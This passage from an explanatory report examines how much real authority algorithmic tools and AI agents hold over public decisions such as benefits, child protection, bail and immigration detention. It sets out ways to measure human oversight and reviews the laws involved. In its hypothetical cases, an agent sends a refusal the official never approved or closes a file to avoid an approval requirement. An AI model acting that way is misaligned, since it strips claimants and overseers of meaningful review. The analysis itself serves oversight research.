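Staff have had mixed feelings about the tool. In interviews summarised by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, some screeners felt pressure to follow it or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. They did not know which data went into the score, and some reran the model with slightly different entries to find out.

Scores can have different effects even where the office's rules treat them alike. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to very high and very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the model relied too heavily on the past and had too little information about the family's present situation. If Allegheny's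 screeners behave similarly, the tool has little effective authority over many of the reports on which it only informs them.

### When there is no time to read

A heavy workload can change a system's effective level from one file to the next, even though the same rules apply to every file. Suppose an official has 450 minutes to deal with 120 files, each with a recommendation. If a file takes 20 minutes to read, she can read 22 in full and has ten minutes left for the other 98, or about six seconds each.

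For the 22 files she reads, the software truly recommends. For the other 98, it comes close to automating the decision, although she signs all 120. If she takes on a sick colleague's files and her total grows to 180, she can still read only 22, so the share she reads falls from 18 to 12 percent even though the software and the rules haven't changed.

How she chooses the files also matters. Suppose 12 of the 120 recommendations are wrong and she catches 80 percent of the errors in files she reads fully. If she reads the first 22 on the pile, she will on average see 2.2 of the wrong ones and correct 1.8. She could instead skim every file for two minutes, which leaves 210 minutes, and spend another 18 minutes on each of the 11 that look oddest. If those 11 include half of the wrong recommendations, she corrects 4.8. But if they are no more likely than the rest to contain an error, she corrects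 fewer than she would by reading the first 22.

Managers may take a low override rate as a sign that they need fewer officials. The remaining staff then read a smaller share of the files and override even less. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, describe a related danger they call dependency. As a government reduces its staff's capacity, taking the work back from the machine becomes harder, even if the machine performs badly. Their argument is theoretical, but it fits an office where staff no longer read whole files.

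### When someone changes the settings

An office can change a system's level without changing the model. Consider a hypothetical report to the Allegheny hotline about two children aged 8 and 10, with a score of 9. Under the 2019 rule, the children were too young for the low-risk protocol, so the screener saw the score and decided. Under the 2024 rule, the same score and ages make dismissal the default. The county changed the protocol's maximum score and minimum age, which moved the tool from informing the screener to setting a default outcome.

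A change can also have a large effect without altering a system's formal level. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a program called the Risk Classification Assessment when it arrests people whom it may deport. The program rates how likely they are to abscond or endanger the public, and used to recommend detention for some and release for others. In 2017 ICE removed the program's option to recommend release. Officers could still release people, so the program remained at the recommend level.

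The New York Civil Liberties Union, which sued over the practice in 2020, obtained figures for the agency's New York office. From 2013 to June 2017, the office released about 47 percent of the people it rated low risk. From then until September 2019, it released 3 percent of them.

The change to the program probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the Trump administration tightened immigration enforcement in the same year. Officers told to detain more people might have done so with the old program too. But the new version made detention easier, because officers who wanted to release someone now always had to go against its recommendation, while the old version had often recommended release.

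A program that can't recommend release also gives the officer less information about the person in front of her. If everyone gets the same advice, the advice carries no information. The people who edited the list of options gained authority at the officers' expense, so it would be odd to say that the program itself did. "A tool that makes recommendations" would have described the program accurately both before and after the edit.

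### When one system feeds another

The rent-support office could divide its work between two systems. The first automatically pays 9,000 of the 10,000 monthly claims and flags the other 1,000. The second examines the flagged claims and recommends refusing 600. Officials follow 95 percent of these recommendations, so they refuse 570 of the flagged claims and grant the other 430.

The office can truthfully say that a human makes every refusal, but the first system determined who could be refused. The officials never saw 90 percent of the claims, and they departed from a recommendation in 30 cases, or 0.3 percent of all claims.

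Checking the officials' work might not reveal a problem in the first system. Suppose half the claims come from the north of the city and half from the south, and equal numbers of households in each fail the rules. The first system flags 800 claims in the north and 200 in the south.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Flagged by the first system | 800 | 200 |
| Recommended for refusal by the second | 480 | 120 |
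| Refused by officials | 456 | 114 |
| Refused, as a share of flagged claims | 57% | 57% |
| Refused, as a share of all claims | 9.1% | 2.3% |

A northern household is four times as likely to lose its support as one in the other district, but an auditor will see this only by starting with all 10,000 claims. Officials refuse 57 percent of flagged claims in both districts, so an auditor who looks only at those may conclude that everyone gets the same treatment.

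Offices tend to describe each system in such a chain separately, saying that the first "only sorts" and the second "only recommends", which makes the chain sound harmless. New York City's child-protection agency defends its algorithms in a similar way. According to *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing*, a sharply critical article in Defector, the agency started with one predictive score in 2018 and now has six algorithms. It maintains that they need no public oversight because they merely put cases in order for staff to review. The agency has published too little to show whether one algorithm's output feeds into another. Even if none does, the order determines which families staff look at when they can't review every case.

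### AI agents that carry out several steps

An AI agent combines several steps in one system. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as software that includes one or more AI models and acts within an environment, for example by opening web pages, running code or editing files. An agent at the rent-support office, given the instruction "deal with this claim", could look up the tenant's records, write to her employer, work out her income and draft the decision.

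Feng and colleagues propose five levels of autonomy, based on the role left to the user. They want developers to choose a level deliberately, since even a very capable agent can ask permission before every action. These levels only partly match the four used for public decisions. The last column below assumes the user is an official and the agent is handling a claim.

| Feng's level | User's role | What the user can do | Nearest of the four levels |
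|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Makes the plan and calls on the agent for help | Inform, or recommend if the agent proposes an outcome |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the agent's plan, shares the work and can take over | Varies by step |
| 3 | Consultant | Comments on the plan and the work, and can pause the agent | Default for steps that she can stop in time |
| 4 | Approver | Sees the plan, but approves only certain actions | Recommend for those actions, automate for the rest |
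| 5 | Observer | Reads the log and can switch the whole agent off | Automate |

At level 5, an official can stop one wrong refusal only by switching off the agent, which also stops work on every other claim. The off-switch therefore doesn't turn the agent's decisions into defaults in any useful sense.

The scale also omits information that matters for public decisions. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. A level 1 agent may therefore wait for instructions before every step without involving a human, if another agent gives them. The tenant is not a user, so the scale doesn't cover whether she can object. An office that relies on the scale needs to record separately which person is responsible for the request and what the tenant can do.

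Other frameworks have begun to adopt the five levels. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting an organisation's own agents by risk, uses them and sets stricter controls for higher levels. This is a sensible first step, but two agents at level 4 may have very different powers. One might only be able to read the tax register, while the other can also send letters and stop payments. Feng and colleagues call these powers agency and deliberately leave them out of their scale.

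*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in their own category because they raise different problems for public values such as accountability. Auditing an agent at the rent-support office would require a record of every page it opened and every message it sent, because it might take different steps to handle two similar claims.

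### Government agents so far

There are few documented uses of agents in government, and they provide little evidence about binding decisions. In May 2025, Wuttke and colleagues wrote that people still rarely had direct experience of AI-enabled government services. Their example of an agent was a hypothetical assistant that fills in and submits an application for a housing subsidy. It would act for the applicant rather than the office, so it would have no authority over the decision.

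In December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration made AI agents available to all its employees for multi-step work, such as reviewing products before they go on sale and supporting inspections. Use is voluntary, and the agency described the agents as assistance for staff. In January 2026, the British government announced that it would work with the AI company Anthropic on an assistant for its website GOV.UK, starting with help for job seekers. These announcements show that governments are putting agents close to decisions, where a change of settings could give them more authority, but they don't establish that an agent has granted or refused anything on its own.

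### Whether approving a plan means approving each step

Suppose an agent shows the official this plan for the tenant with severance pay: "Collect income records, compare income with the limit, send the decision." The official approves the plan. The agent then finds income of €4,100 for March, counts it as ordinary pay and sends a refusal.

The official approved the comparison with the limit, but not counting the severance payment as income, because she didn't know about it. Her approval was closer to writing a general rule than to deciding a claim. Approving a plan should count as approving a step only if the official can see what that step would do to the tenant in question. If the plan had read "Count €4,100 from March as income and refuse", with the payslip next to it, her approval would have covered the refusal. As it was, the agent automated the refusal, even though she had approved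 the plan that led to it.

Plans also change while the agent carries them out. If the employer doesn't reply, the agent might estimate the missing income from another month. The official who approved the original plan has not approved this estimate and may never hear of it. The agent can also make small errors after the plan is approved, and these add up. If it gets each of five steps right 98 percent of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all five right on about 90 percent of claims (0.98⁵). Around 960 of the 10,000 claims would contain at least one faulty step, though not all of those would have the wrong outcome.

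Requiring officials to approve every step would mean 50,000 approvals a month. In their 750 working hours, they would have 54 seconds for each. They would soon be clicking "approve" without reading. Feng and colleagues call this problem rubber stamping and leave it as an open question.

Requiring an official's approval just before a refusal letter goes out would help the tenant most. By then the agent has collected the records and made its choices, so the official can see that it counted the March payment as income. If a fifth of the claims are heading for refusal and officials approve only those refusals, they have 22.5 minutes for each. They would still need random checks to find wrongly granted claims.

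The office also has to define which actions need approval. If the agent needs approval only to refuse a claim, it might still close the tenant's file as "incomplete" because her employer has not replied. She would get no money, just as if it had refused her claim, and no official would have approved anything. Requiring approval for every action that ends, reduces or delays a payment would prevent this.

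Such a rule works only as long as the office knows what the agent can do. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy an agent may have. The certificate would lapse when the agent received new tools or moved to a new environment. If the rent-support office obtained a certificate for an agent that drafts letters and later connected that agent to the payment system, the office would have to apply again, even if the model and instructions had not changed.

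## Measuring the authority a system has in use

A certificate for an agent, like an office manual, states what a system is allowed to do. Finding out how much authority the system has in use requires following claims through the office and then testing how officials respond to its output. Following the claims mostly takes patience, but testing the responses requires data that few offices collect.

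### Assigning the formal level

1. List every step from the tenant's first contact to the last letter, including steps that staff don't think of as decisions, such as choosing a queue.
2. For each step, write down what takes effect if no official does anything.
3. If something takes effect, write down who can stop it beforehand and whether that person hears of it in time.
4. Use these answers to assign one of the four levels. If nothing takes effect, check whether the output names an outcome, which separates recommending from informing.
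5. Test how far the output settles the outcome in practice.

Managers may describe the procedure they designed rather than the one staff follow, so it is safer to track twenty real claims than to ask them. At the rent-support office, tracking claims gives the levels already described, from automated intake to a default for the Friday letters.

One step may need two rows, because officials may read one kind of proposal and accept another without reading it. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, describes a recruitment process in which a hiring manager considers a successful candidate's score, profile and responses, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low score. The rent-support office should likewise test proposed refusals separately from proposed grants.

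### Why the override rate settles nothing

Offices often start with the override rate because their software already records it. But as the Polish and Spanish cases showed, the rate is hard to interpret. Officials who depart from 2 percent of proposals may be correcting every mistake made by very accurate software, or they may be approving nearly everything without reading it.

According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted monitoring to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. An office can also test whether the person has any actual influence on the result, a question from European guidelines quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish regulator AEPD.

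### Planting errors

The most direct test uses files in which the office knows the software's proposal is wrong. Suppose the office creates files for 200 fictional tenants who qualify, makes the software propose refusing all of them, and mixes the files into the ordinary queue. If officials catch 50 of these errors, the estimated catch rate is 25 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19 to 31 percent.

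The office should also plant 200 correct proposals, because an official who rejected a quarter of all proposals at random would also catch 25 percent of the wrong ones. If officials depart from four of the correct proposals, or 2 percent, they are 12.5 times as likely to depart from a wrong proposal as from a right one. That ratio is high enough to improve on software that is right 90 percent of the time, which requires a ratio above 9, but not on software that is right 95 percent of the time, which requires a ratio above 19.

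Planted files have to look real. Many airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of prohibited items into X-rays of passengers' bags. Some of these images look unrealistic, and some are much harder to spot than others, so a screener's score may partly depend on which ones appeared. In a benefits office, an invented tenant needs register entries, payslips and an employer who answers the phone. The test also covers only the errors its designer thought of. If none of the 200 files contains a severance payment, the 25 percent may not apply to the tenant whose claim failed because of one.

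Two regulators recommend such tests, though neither reports any results. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) wrote its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) for EU institutions. It suggests regularly planting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, but only where this doesn't affect individuals or harm the operators' work. ICO's *Human review* lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option.

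The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, tests a whole procedure this way by sending fictitious applicants to the federal marketplace for subsidised health insurance. GAO reports that the marketplace approved all four fictitious applicants for 2024. Axios' *Obamacare exchanges vulnerable to fraud* (2025) reports that 18 of 20 others had subsidised coverage as of September 2025. GAO calls the results illustrative and doesn't generalise from them to real enrollees. The approvals reveal a weak procedure, but they don't show how much authority any system in it has, because it isn't clear from them whether software or a person approved each applicant.

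### Timing the review and counting the pages

Most case software can log how long an official had a file open and which documents she looked at. These logs cost little and cover every claim. A witness in testimony on openparliament.ca used "quasi-automation" for a process in which somebody looks at the result for three to five seconds.

Logs of how long a file stayed open are better at showing that an official didn't check it properly than that they did. Nobody reads a payslip in four seconds, but a file can stay open for twenty minutes while the official is away from the desk. A short review can also be a good one if the official spoke to the tenant the day before. Once staff know that managers track this time, they can leave files open longer without reading more.

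Officials can catch an error from the file only if they open the page that shows it. If a severance payment appears only on the payslip, and officials open the payslip in 30 percent of the claims where the payment matters, they can catch at most 30 percent of the errors involving it from the file.

### Hiding the recommendation at random

Planted errors show how often officials resist a wrong proposal. To find out how far proposals change decisions on real claims, the office can hide them for a random half:

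1. The software calculates a proposal for every claim.
2. A random draw decides whether the official sees it.
3. She decides the claim either way.
4. The office takes the claims that the software would refuse and compares how often officials refused them in each half.

The software has to make a proposal even for the half of claims where officials won't see it, since otherwise nobody would know which of those claims to compare. The office also has to hide some proposals to grant. If it hid only refusals, officials would soon learn that an empty box means "refuse".

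Suppose that each half contains 1,000 claims that the software would refuse. Officials refuse 98 percent of them when they see the recommendation and 80 percent when they don't. The effect is 18 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.98·0.02/1000 + 0.80·0.20/1000) ≈ 0.0134.

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of 2.6 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 15 to 21 points.

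Officials would have refused 80 of every 100 claims anyway, and the recommendation led them to refuse another 18 on balance, which accounts for the 98 percent agreement. If the recommendation never leads an official to grant a claim she would otherwise have refused, it changed her decision in 18 of the 20 claims she would otherwise have granted, or 90 percent. In another office with the same 2 percent override rate, officials might refuse 97 percent of claims without any advice, so the recommendation would add one percentage point.

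The drawback is that hiding half of a month's 10,000 proposals would leave officials to judge 5,000 claims from scratch. That would take 2,500 hours at half an hour each, and they have 750. The office could instead hide 300 a month, about 60 of them refusals. After six months it would have 360 hidden refusals to compare with several thousand visible ones, and the same 18-point estimate would have an interval of roughly 14 to 22.

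With invented results for the other steps, the finished record looks like this:

| Step | What takes effect without a human act | Formal level | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | The rejection of an incomplete form | Automate | Count the rejected forms that staff re-enter by hand | 3% |
| Checking records | Nothing | Inform | Log the pages opened | Officials open payslips in 30% of claims |
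| Eligibility | Nothing | Recommend | Plant errors; hide proposals at random | Officials catch 25% of wrong refusals; seeing the proposal adds 18 points to refusals |
| Amount | The monthly payment | Automate | Log manual changes | None, because the screen allows none |
| Notice | The letter, on Friday evening | Default | Log the letters opened and held back | Officials open 4% and hold back 1% |

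The first row shows that effective authority can also be smaller than formal authority. Nobody is allowed to overrule the intake software, but staff at the counter sometimes bypass it by typing in the form themselves.

### Influence and correctness

An effect of 18 points shows that the recommendation changes officials' decisions, but doesn't show whether it improves them. Suppose 850 of the 1,000 tenants in each group fail the rules. Without the recommendation, officials refuse 800 tenants, 40 of them wrongly, and miss 90 who should have been refused, for a total of 130 errors. With it, they refuse 980, 140 of them wrongly, and miss 10, for a total of 150. The total hardly changes, but wrong refusals more than triple. If 970 of the tenants in each group had failed the rules, most of the added refusals would have been correct.

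To tell these situations apart, the office needs someone to decide a sample of claims from both groups again, without knowing which group each claim came from. It can't pick out the 180 claims whose decisions the recommendation changed, because it sees each claim under only one condition.

Researchers call the desirable behaviour appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes two ways to fall short: over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures it with two rates. Both count only cases in which a person's first judgement differed from the advice and one of the two was right:

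relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / all cases where the advice was right and the first judgement wrong

relative self-reliance = right judgements kept / all cases where the first judgement was right and the advice wrong

Suppose officials record their own judgement on 300 claims before they see the software's proposals, and disagree with it on 60. The software is right on 40 of these and the officials on 20. If the officials switch to the software's answer in 30 of the 40, their relative AI reliance is 75 percent. If they keep their own answer in 8 of the 20, their relative self-reliance is 40 percent. They end up right on 38 of the 60 claims, two fewer than if they had always followed the software. Either rate alone would be easy to game, since an official who always follows the software scores 100 percent on the first and zero on the second. The doctors who ended up right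 in about 64 percent of both kinds of disagreement had nearly equal rates.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also uses the person's own prediction. It compares the person's results with the best that anyone could get by combining that prediction with the advice, which shows whether there was much to gain. But officials who write down a judgement first may be more willing to defend it, so the rates may look better in the test than in everyday work.

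### A bail court in Wisconsin

Tests on real public decisions are rare. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) went through 35 systematic reviews of AI in government for *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* and were surprised to find so little about automation bias.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial closest to the rent-support example, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest there, a judge decides whether the defendant must post cash bail or may leave on a signed promise to return. Court staff calculated risk scores and a recommendation for every case, but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and prosecutors could not see them, so nobody could choose which group a case went into.

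Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, give the results for 1,891 cases from the first year:

| What the tool advised | Cash bail when the judge did not see the advice | Cash bail when the judge saw it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) | +8 points |
| Release on a signature | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) | −3 points |
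| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) | Less than 1 point |

When the tool advised cash bail, seeing that advice made the judge 8 percentage points more likely to impose it (interval roughly 1 to 16). The overall rate barely changed because the judge also imposed cash bail less often when the tool advised against it. Imai and colleagues reported little overall effect on decisions, which is true of the total but could mislead a reader looking for the tool's influence. The judge agreed with the tool in 70 percent of cases without seeing its advice and in 76 percent after seeing it, so the tool had some effective authority, but far less than the invented tool in the rent-support office.

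Measuring accuracy is harder here, because nobody can observe what a defendant would have done if the judge had let him go without bail. Randomisation offers a way round. Let *n* be the share of defendants who would return to court if released on a signature, *r*₀ the share whom the judge released and who did return, and *r*₁ the share whom the judge released and who did not. The judge wrongly demands bail from *n* − *r*₀ and wrongly releases *r*₁, so the error rate is

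*n* − *r*₀ + *r*₁.

Nobody knows *n*, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when one error rate is subtracted from the other. Imai and colleagues report that, of the 943 defendants whose cases the judge decided without the advice, 487 were released and returned to court, and 218 were released and missed a court date. Of the 948 whose cases were decided with the advice, the counts were 484 and 221. The error rate was therefore 0.8 percentage points higher with the advice, with a margin of about 7 points either way.

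Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy. They also estimated that following the tool alone would have led to worse decisions, mostly by requiring bail from people who didn't need it. The margin of error is wide enough to allow for a modest benefit or harm, and the trial covered only one judge.

### A child-protection agency in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) ran a larger trial in a Colorado county that uses a risk score much like Allegheny's. Teams of social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For 17 months, a random draw by household determined whether a team could see the score, and children stayed in the same group if someone reported them again. The trial covered 4,681 children. According to the teams' notes, they looked up the score in at least 73 percent of the cases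 where they could.

The teams investigated about as many families as before and didn't visit high-scoring children more often. A test that only measured whether people followed the score would have found almost no authority. Yet children in the group with the score later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Grimon and Mills think the score, which summarises a family's past, left the teams freer to discuss recent changes. An informing system can thus influence decisions without pulling them towards its output. Finding that influence requires comparing what happens to people with and without the system, not just how often decisions match its output.

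The evidence for the benefit is fairly good but not overwhelming. The confidence interval for the effect on injuries just includes zero (*p* = 0.07), while the effect on a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit is statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). Much of the explanation for the benefit came from the teams' notes. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a paper on college advising, recommends collecting such records in every trial, along with the outputs that staff saw.

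### What a short trial can miss

Both trials showed staff the advice on some cases and hid it on others. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) argues that this can change how people respond to the advice. A judge who sees a score in only half of her cases may ignore it to stay consistent across all of them. The trial would then understate how much the score would influence her if she saw it in every case. The argument rests on models and simulations, so it doesn't show how large this risk was in Dane County.

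Habits also take time to form. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with repeated use. They separate effects that a simple comparison mixes together. Suppose a large benefits agency looks at claims that its software would refuse, a year after introducing it:

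| Officials | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Have never seen the proposals | 80% |
| See them for the first time | 90% |
| Have seen them all year | 98% |
| Saw them all year and have just lost them | 86% |

The full effect of 18 points consists of an immediate effect of 10 and another 8 from habituation. The last row shows a 6-point change in how officials decide on their own, which Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect. If the agency only hid proposals at random from experienced officials, it might compare 98 with 86 and report an effect of 12 points.

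To measure all of these, Wang and Baiocchi would randomly assign the officials to groups. Some would always see the advice, some would never see it, and others would start or stop seeing it on staggered dates. An agency with 500 officials could do this, but the rent-support office has only five. It could still follow the EDPS's advice to test staff periodically without the system.

A checklist is a quicker alternative to testing. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give items such as whether a stop button exists and whether staff have heard about automation bias. An auditor can check these quickly, but they don't show whether anyone presses the button in time. Tests are slow, need people trained in experiments, and may produce results that don't apply to other offices. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist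 first and testing where it leaves doubt, which is sensible provided the auditor recognises that a system can pass every item and still need testing.

### Experimenting on live claims

Randomly assigning which screen an official sees can change whether a tenant gets help with her rent. She hasn't agreed to take part in the test, and a neighbour with the same income may get a different answer because his official saw a different screen. But an office that has never run a test already exposes every tenant to a tool with unknown effects, without learning what those effects are.

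In Colorado, the children in the control group were probably worse off without the score. If they made up about half of the children and the estimate is right, they had around 80 more injury admissions than they would have had with it. But nobody knew beforehand which group would do better, and many critics expected such scores to do harm. When the trial ended, the county made the tool available for all newly reported children. The social workers knew about the trial, and in Wisconsin a university ethics board had approved the experiment.

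A benefits office, unlike a bail court, can record a decision before acting on it. An official decides with or without the recommendation, the office records her answer, and a second official checks every refusal before the letter goes out. The office uses the first official's answers for the measurement, but where she refused, the tenant receives the second official's answer. Checking all 1,780 refusals in the example (980 and 800) would take 890 hours, so this method suits a small trial better than a large one. Officials may also take less care if they know a colleague will check their refusals.

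Planting an error in a real tenant's claim is much harder to defend than hiding a proposal, since the office would knowingly risk a wrong refusal. The office can avoid that risk by using invented tenants or copies of closed files. Staff deserve some protection too. If five officials share 200 test files, each gets 40, and a catch rate of 25 percent then has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which is too imprecise to rank people. The EDPS also wants failures to lead to a review of the system instead of a search for someone to blame.

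### What public registers reveal

People outside the office usually can't run any of these tests. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom publish registers in which public bodies describe their algorithms, including the role people play. A good entry lets a reader attempt the first four steps of the procedure. Canada, for instance, disclosed in its published impact assessment for its visa software that officers don't see the sorting rules.

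Effective authority is much harder to determine from an entry. An entry that says "The software advises and an official makes the final decision" would be accurate whether officials catch 25 percent or 95 percent of wrong refusals. An entry without dated thresholds would also not show a change of settings like the one in Allegheny County.

A missing entry is weak evidence that an office uses no AI system, because staff may use unapproved chatbots, as some British asylum caseworkers did.

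Registers could fill much of this gap by printing a table like the rent-support office's, with the date and sample size of each test. If the software changed in March and the office last planted errors in January, a reader would know that the 25 percent figure came from an older version.

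## How laws draw the lines

A city can know the level of every step and still not know its legal duties, because most legislators have based those duties on other criteria. Depending on the country, the criterion may be whether a machine decided alone, how much its output influenced the outcome, or whether the law left any discretion. Three invented systems at the rent-support office show how much the choice of criterion matters.

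- *The summary.* A language model condenses a tenant's letters and payslips into half a page. An official reads it and decides whether the tenant qualifies.
- *The quick refusal.* A statistical model built from past claims proposes "refuse", and an official approves the proposal in about six seconds.
- *The presumed debt.* A program spreads a tenant's yearly income evenly over the months, as Robodebt did, and the office demands money back unless she proves the figure wrong.

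On the four-level scale, the summary informs, the quick refusal is a recommendation, and the presumed debt is a default.

### Decisions that a machine makes alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so a public office must comply even if the person affected never invokes the right.

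An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards. A benefits office will normally need an authorising law, because it has no contract with the tenant and her consent would hardly be free when she needs help with her rent.

Stopping rent support clearly has a legal effect, so most disputes would be about the word "solely". Under guidelines from the European data protection authorities, an office can't escape the prohibition just by having someone click "approve", even though a literal reading of the word would allow it. Oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the person doing it must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

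The Court of Justice went further on 7 December 2023, when it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it explained the method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. If the court had accepted that argument, neither company would have owed her a proper explanation, because the agency would have made no decision and the lender did not know how the score worked.

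A public body that buys risk scores from a company, or receives them from another agency, could be in the same position as the lender. It is less clear how much the ruling adds when one office both calculates the score and decides the claim. The tenant can then put her questions to that office, and the dispute is again about whether its official reviewed the score or simply approved it.

It is also hard to prove whether a decision "draws strongly" on a score. According to the German court that referred the case, a score that was too low led to a refusal in almost every loan application. That shows how often lenders' decisions agreed with the score, but they might have refused many of the same people without it. An office that wants to show that its officials don't draw strongly on a score would need to run a trial that hides the score from them at random.

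Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, appeared to drop the change in an early draft, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

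They later brought back a much narrower amendment. Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, keeps the prohibition and all three exceptions, and clarifies only the exception for contracts. Under the May draft in Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an organisation could automate a decision that a contract requires even if a person could make it. If several automated methods worked equally well, the organisation should use the least intrusive one.

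The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin once the Parliament has its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until the two sides agree, the current Article 22 applies. The clarification in the May draft would matter to banks and insurers but hardly to the rent-support office, which decides claims under public law rather than a contract.

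### Meaningful human involvement

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten the rules on automated decisions. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The test therefore depends at least partly on the authority an official exercises in practice. The power to reject a system's proposal isn't enough if the official doesn't assess the claim.

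The Act doesn't define "meaningful". It only requires anyone who applies the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Profiling counts against the quick refusal, because the model evaluates the tenant by her resemblance to earlier claimants.

The consequences of failing the test have also changed. Before the Act, UK organisations needed a narrow exception to make significant decisions solely by machine. Now they may generally do so if they provide safeguards. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive framework, and notes that the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions.

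The safeguards require the office to tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, quotes the UK's data protection regulator calling the new arrangement "a right of challenge with safeguards". Such a right protects only the people who use it, and in Michigan most of the wrongly accused never appealed.

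Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. If a decision rests even partly on such data, the office may automate it only with the person's explicit consent or, broadly, where there is a substantial public interest and a basis in law or contract. These rules may therefore apply to a tenant's claim if she encloses a doctor's letter to show hardship. The office would have to detect the letter before its software decided the claim, and software that reads only the income fields could not detect it.

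The Act doesn't distinguish between default and automate, because it doesn't require the safeguards to operate before a refusal takes effect. Ministers can add that requirement, since they may regulate how and when an office must provide each safeguard. If both houses of Parliament approve, ministers can also declare whether a certain kind of review counts as meaningful human involvement. This could give offices welcome certainty, but it could also allow a six-second approval to count as meaningful involvement regardless of what the official does in that time.

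The regulator's guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026), was a consultation draft in March 2026. The law firm Wiggin summarises its approach as three questions: does a system make a decision about a person, is that decision significant, and is it solely automated? The draft gives "decision" a broad meaning, so sending a claim to a slower queue might qualify, but the delay would still have to affect the tenant significantly. The ICO's draft impact assessment from May (ICO, 2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

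According to a commentary on recruitment from the legal publisher Chambers, human involvement counts only if the person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. A person who reviews a refusal only on appeal therefore provides one of the safeguards, but doesn't make the original decision any less automated. The tenant's chance to object doesn't count as human involvement either, because the test is about people acting for the office.

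The same Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Suppose the rent-support office schedules a refusal for Friday, and an official could stop it but never opens the file. The refusal is solely automated under the general test, but would not be under the intelligence services' test, because the official had the opportunity to stop it.

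A third variant, for the police and other law enforcement bodies, covers only decisions with adverse effects, whereas the general rules also cover favourable ones. Police may withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This is one of the few places where a law requires a person to review a decision even if nobody has complained.

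### Influence on the outcome

The EU's AI Act of 2024 approaches the matter from the system's side. It puts strict duties on "high-risk" AI systems and lists the uses that count, including software with which public authorities judge eligibility for essential benefits or decide to grant, reduce or reclaim them. Under Article 6(3), a system on the list escapes the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption is available for four kinds of work:

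- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type
- improving something that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
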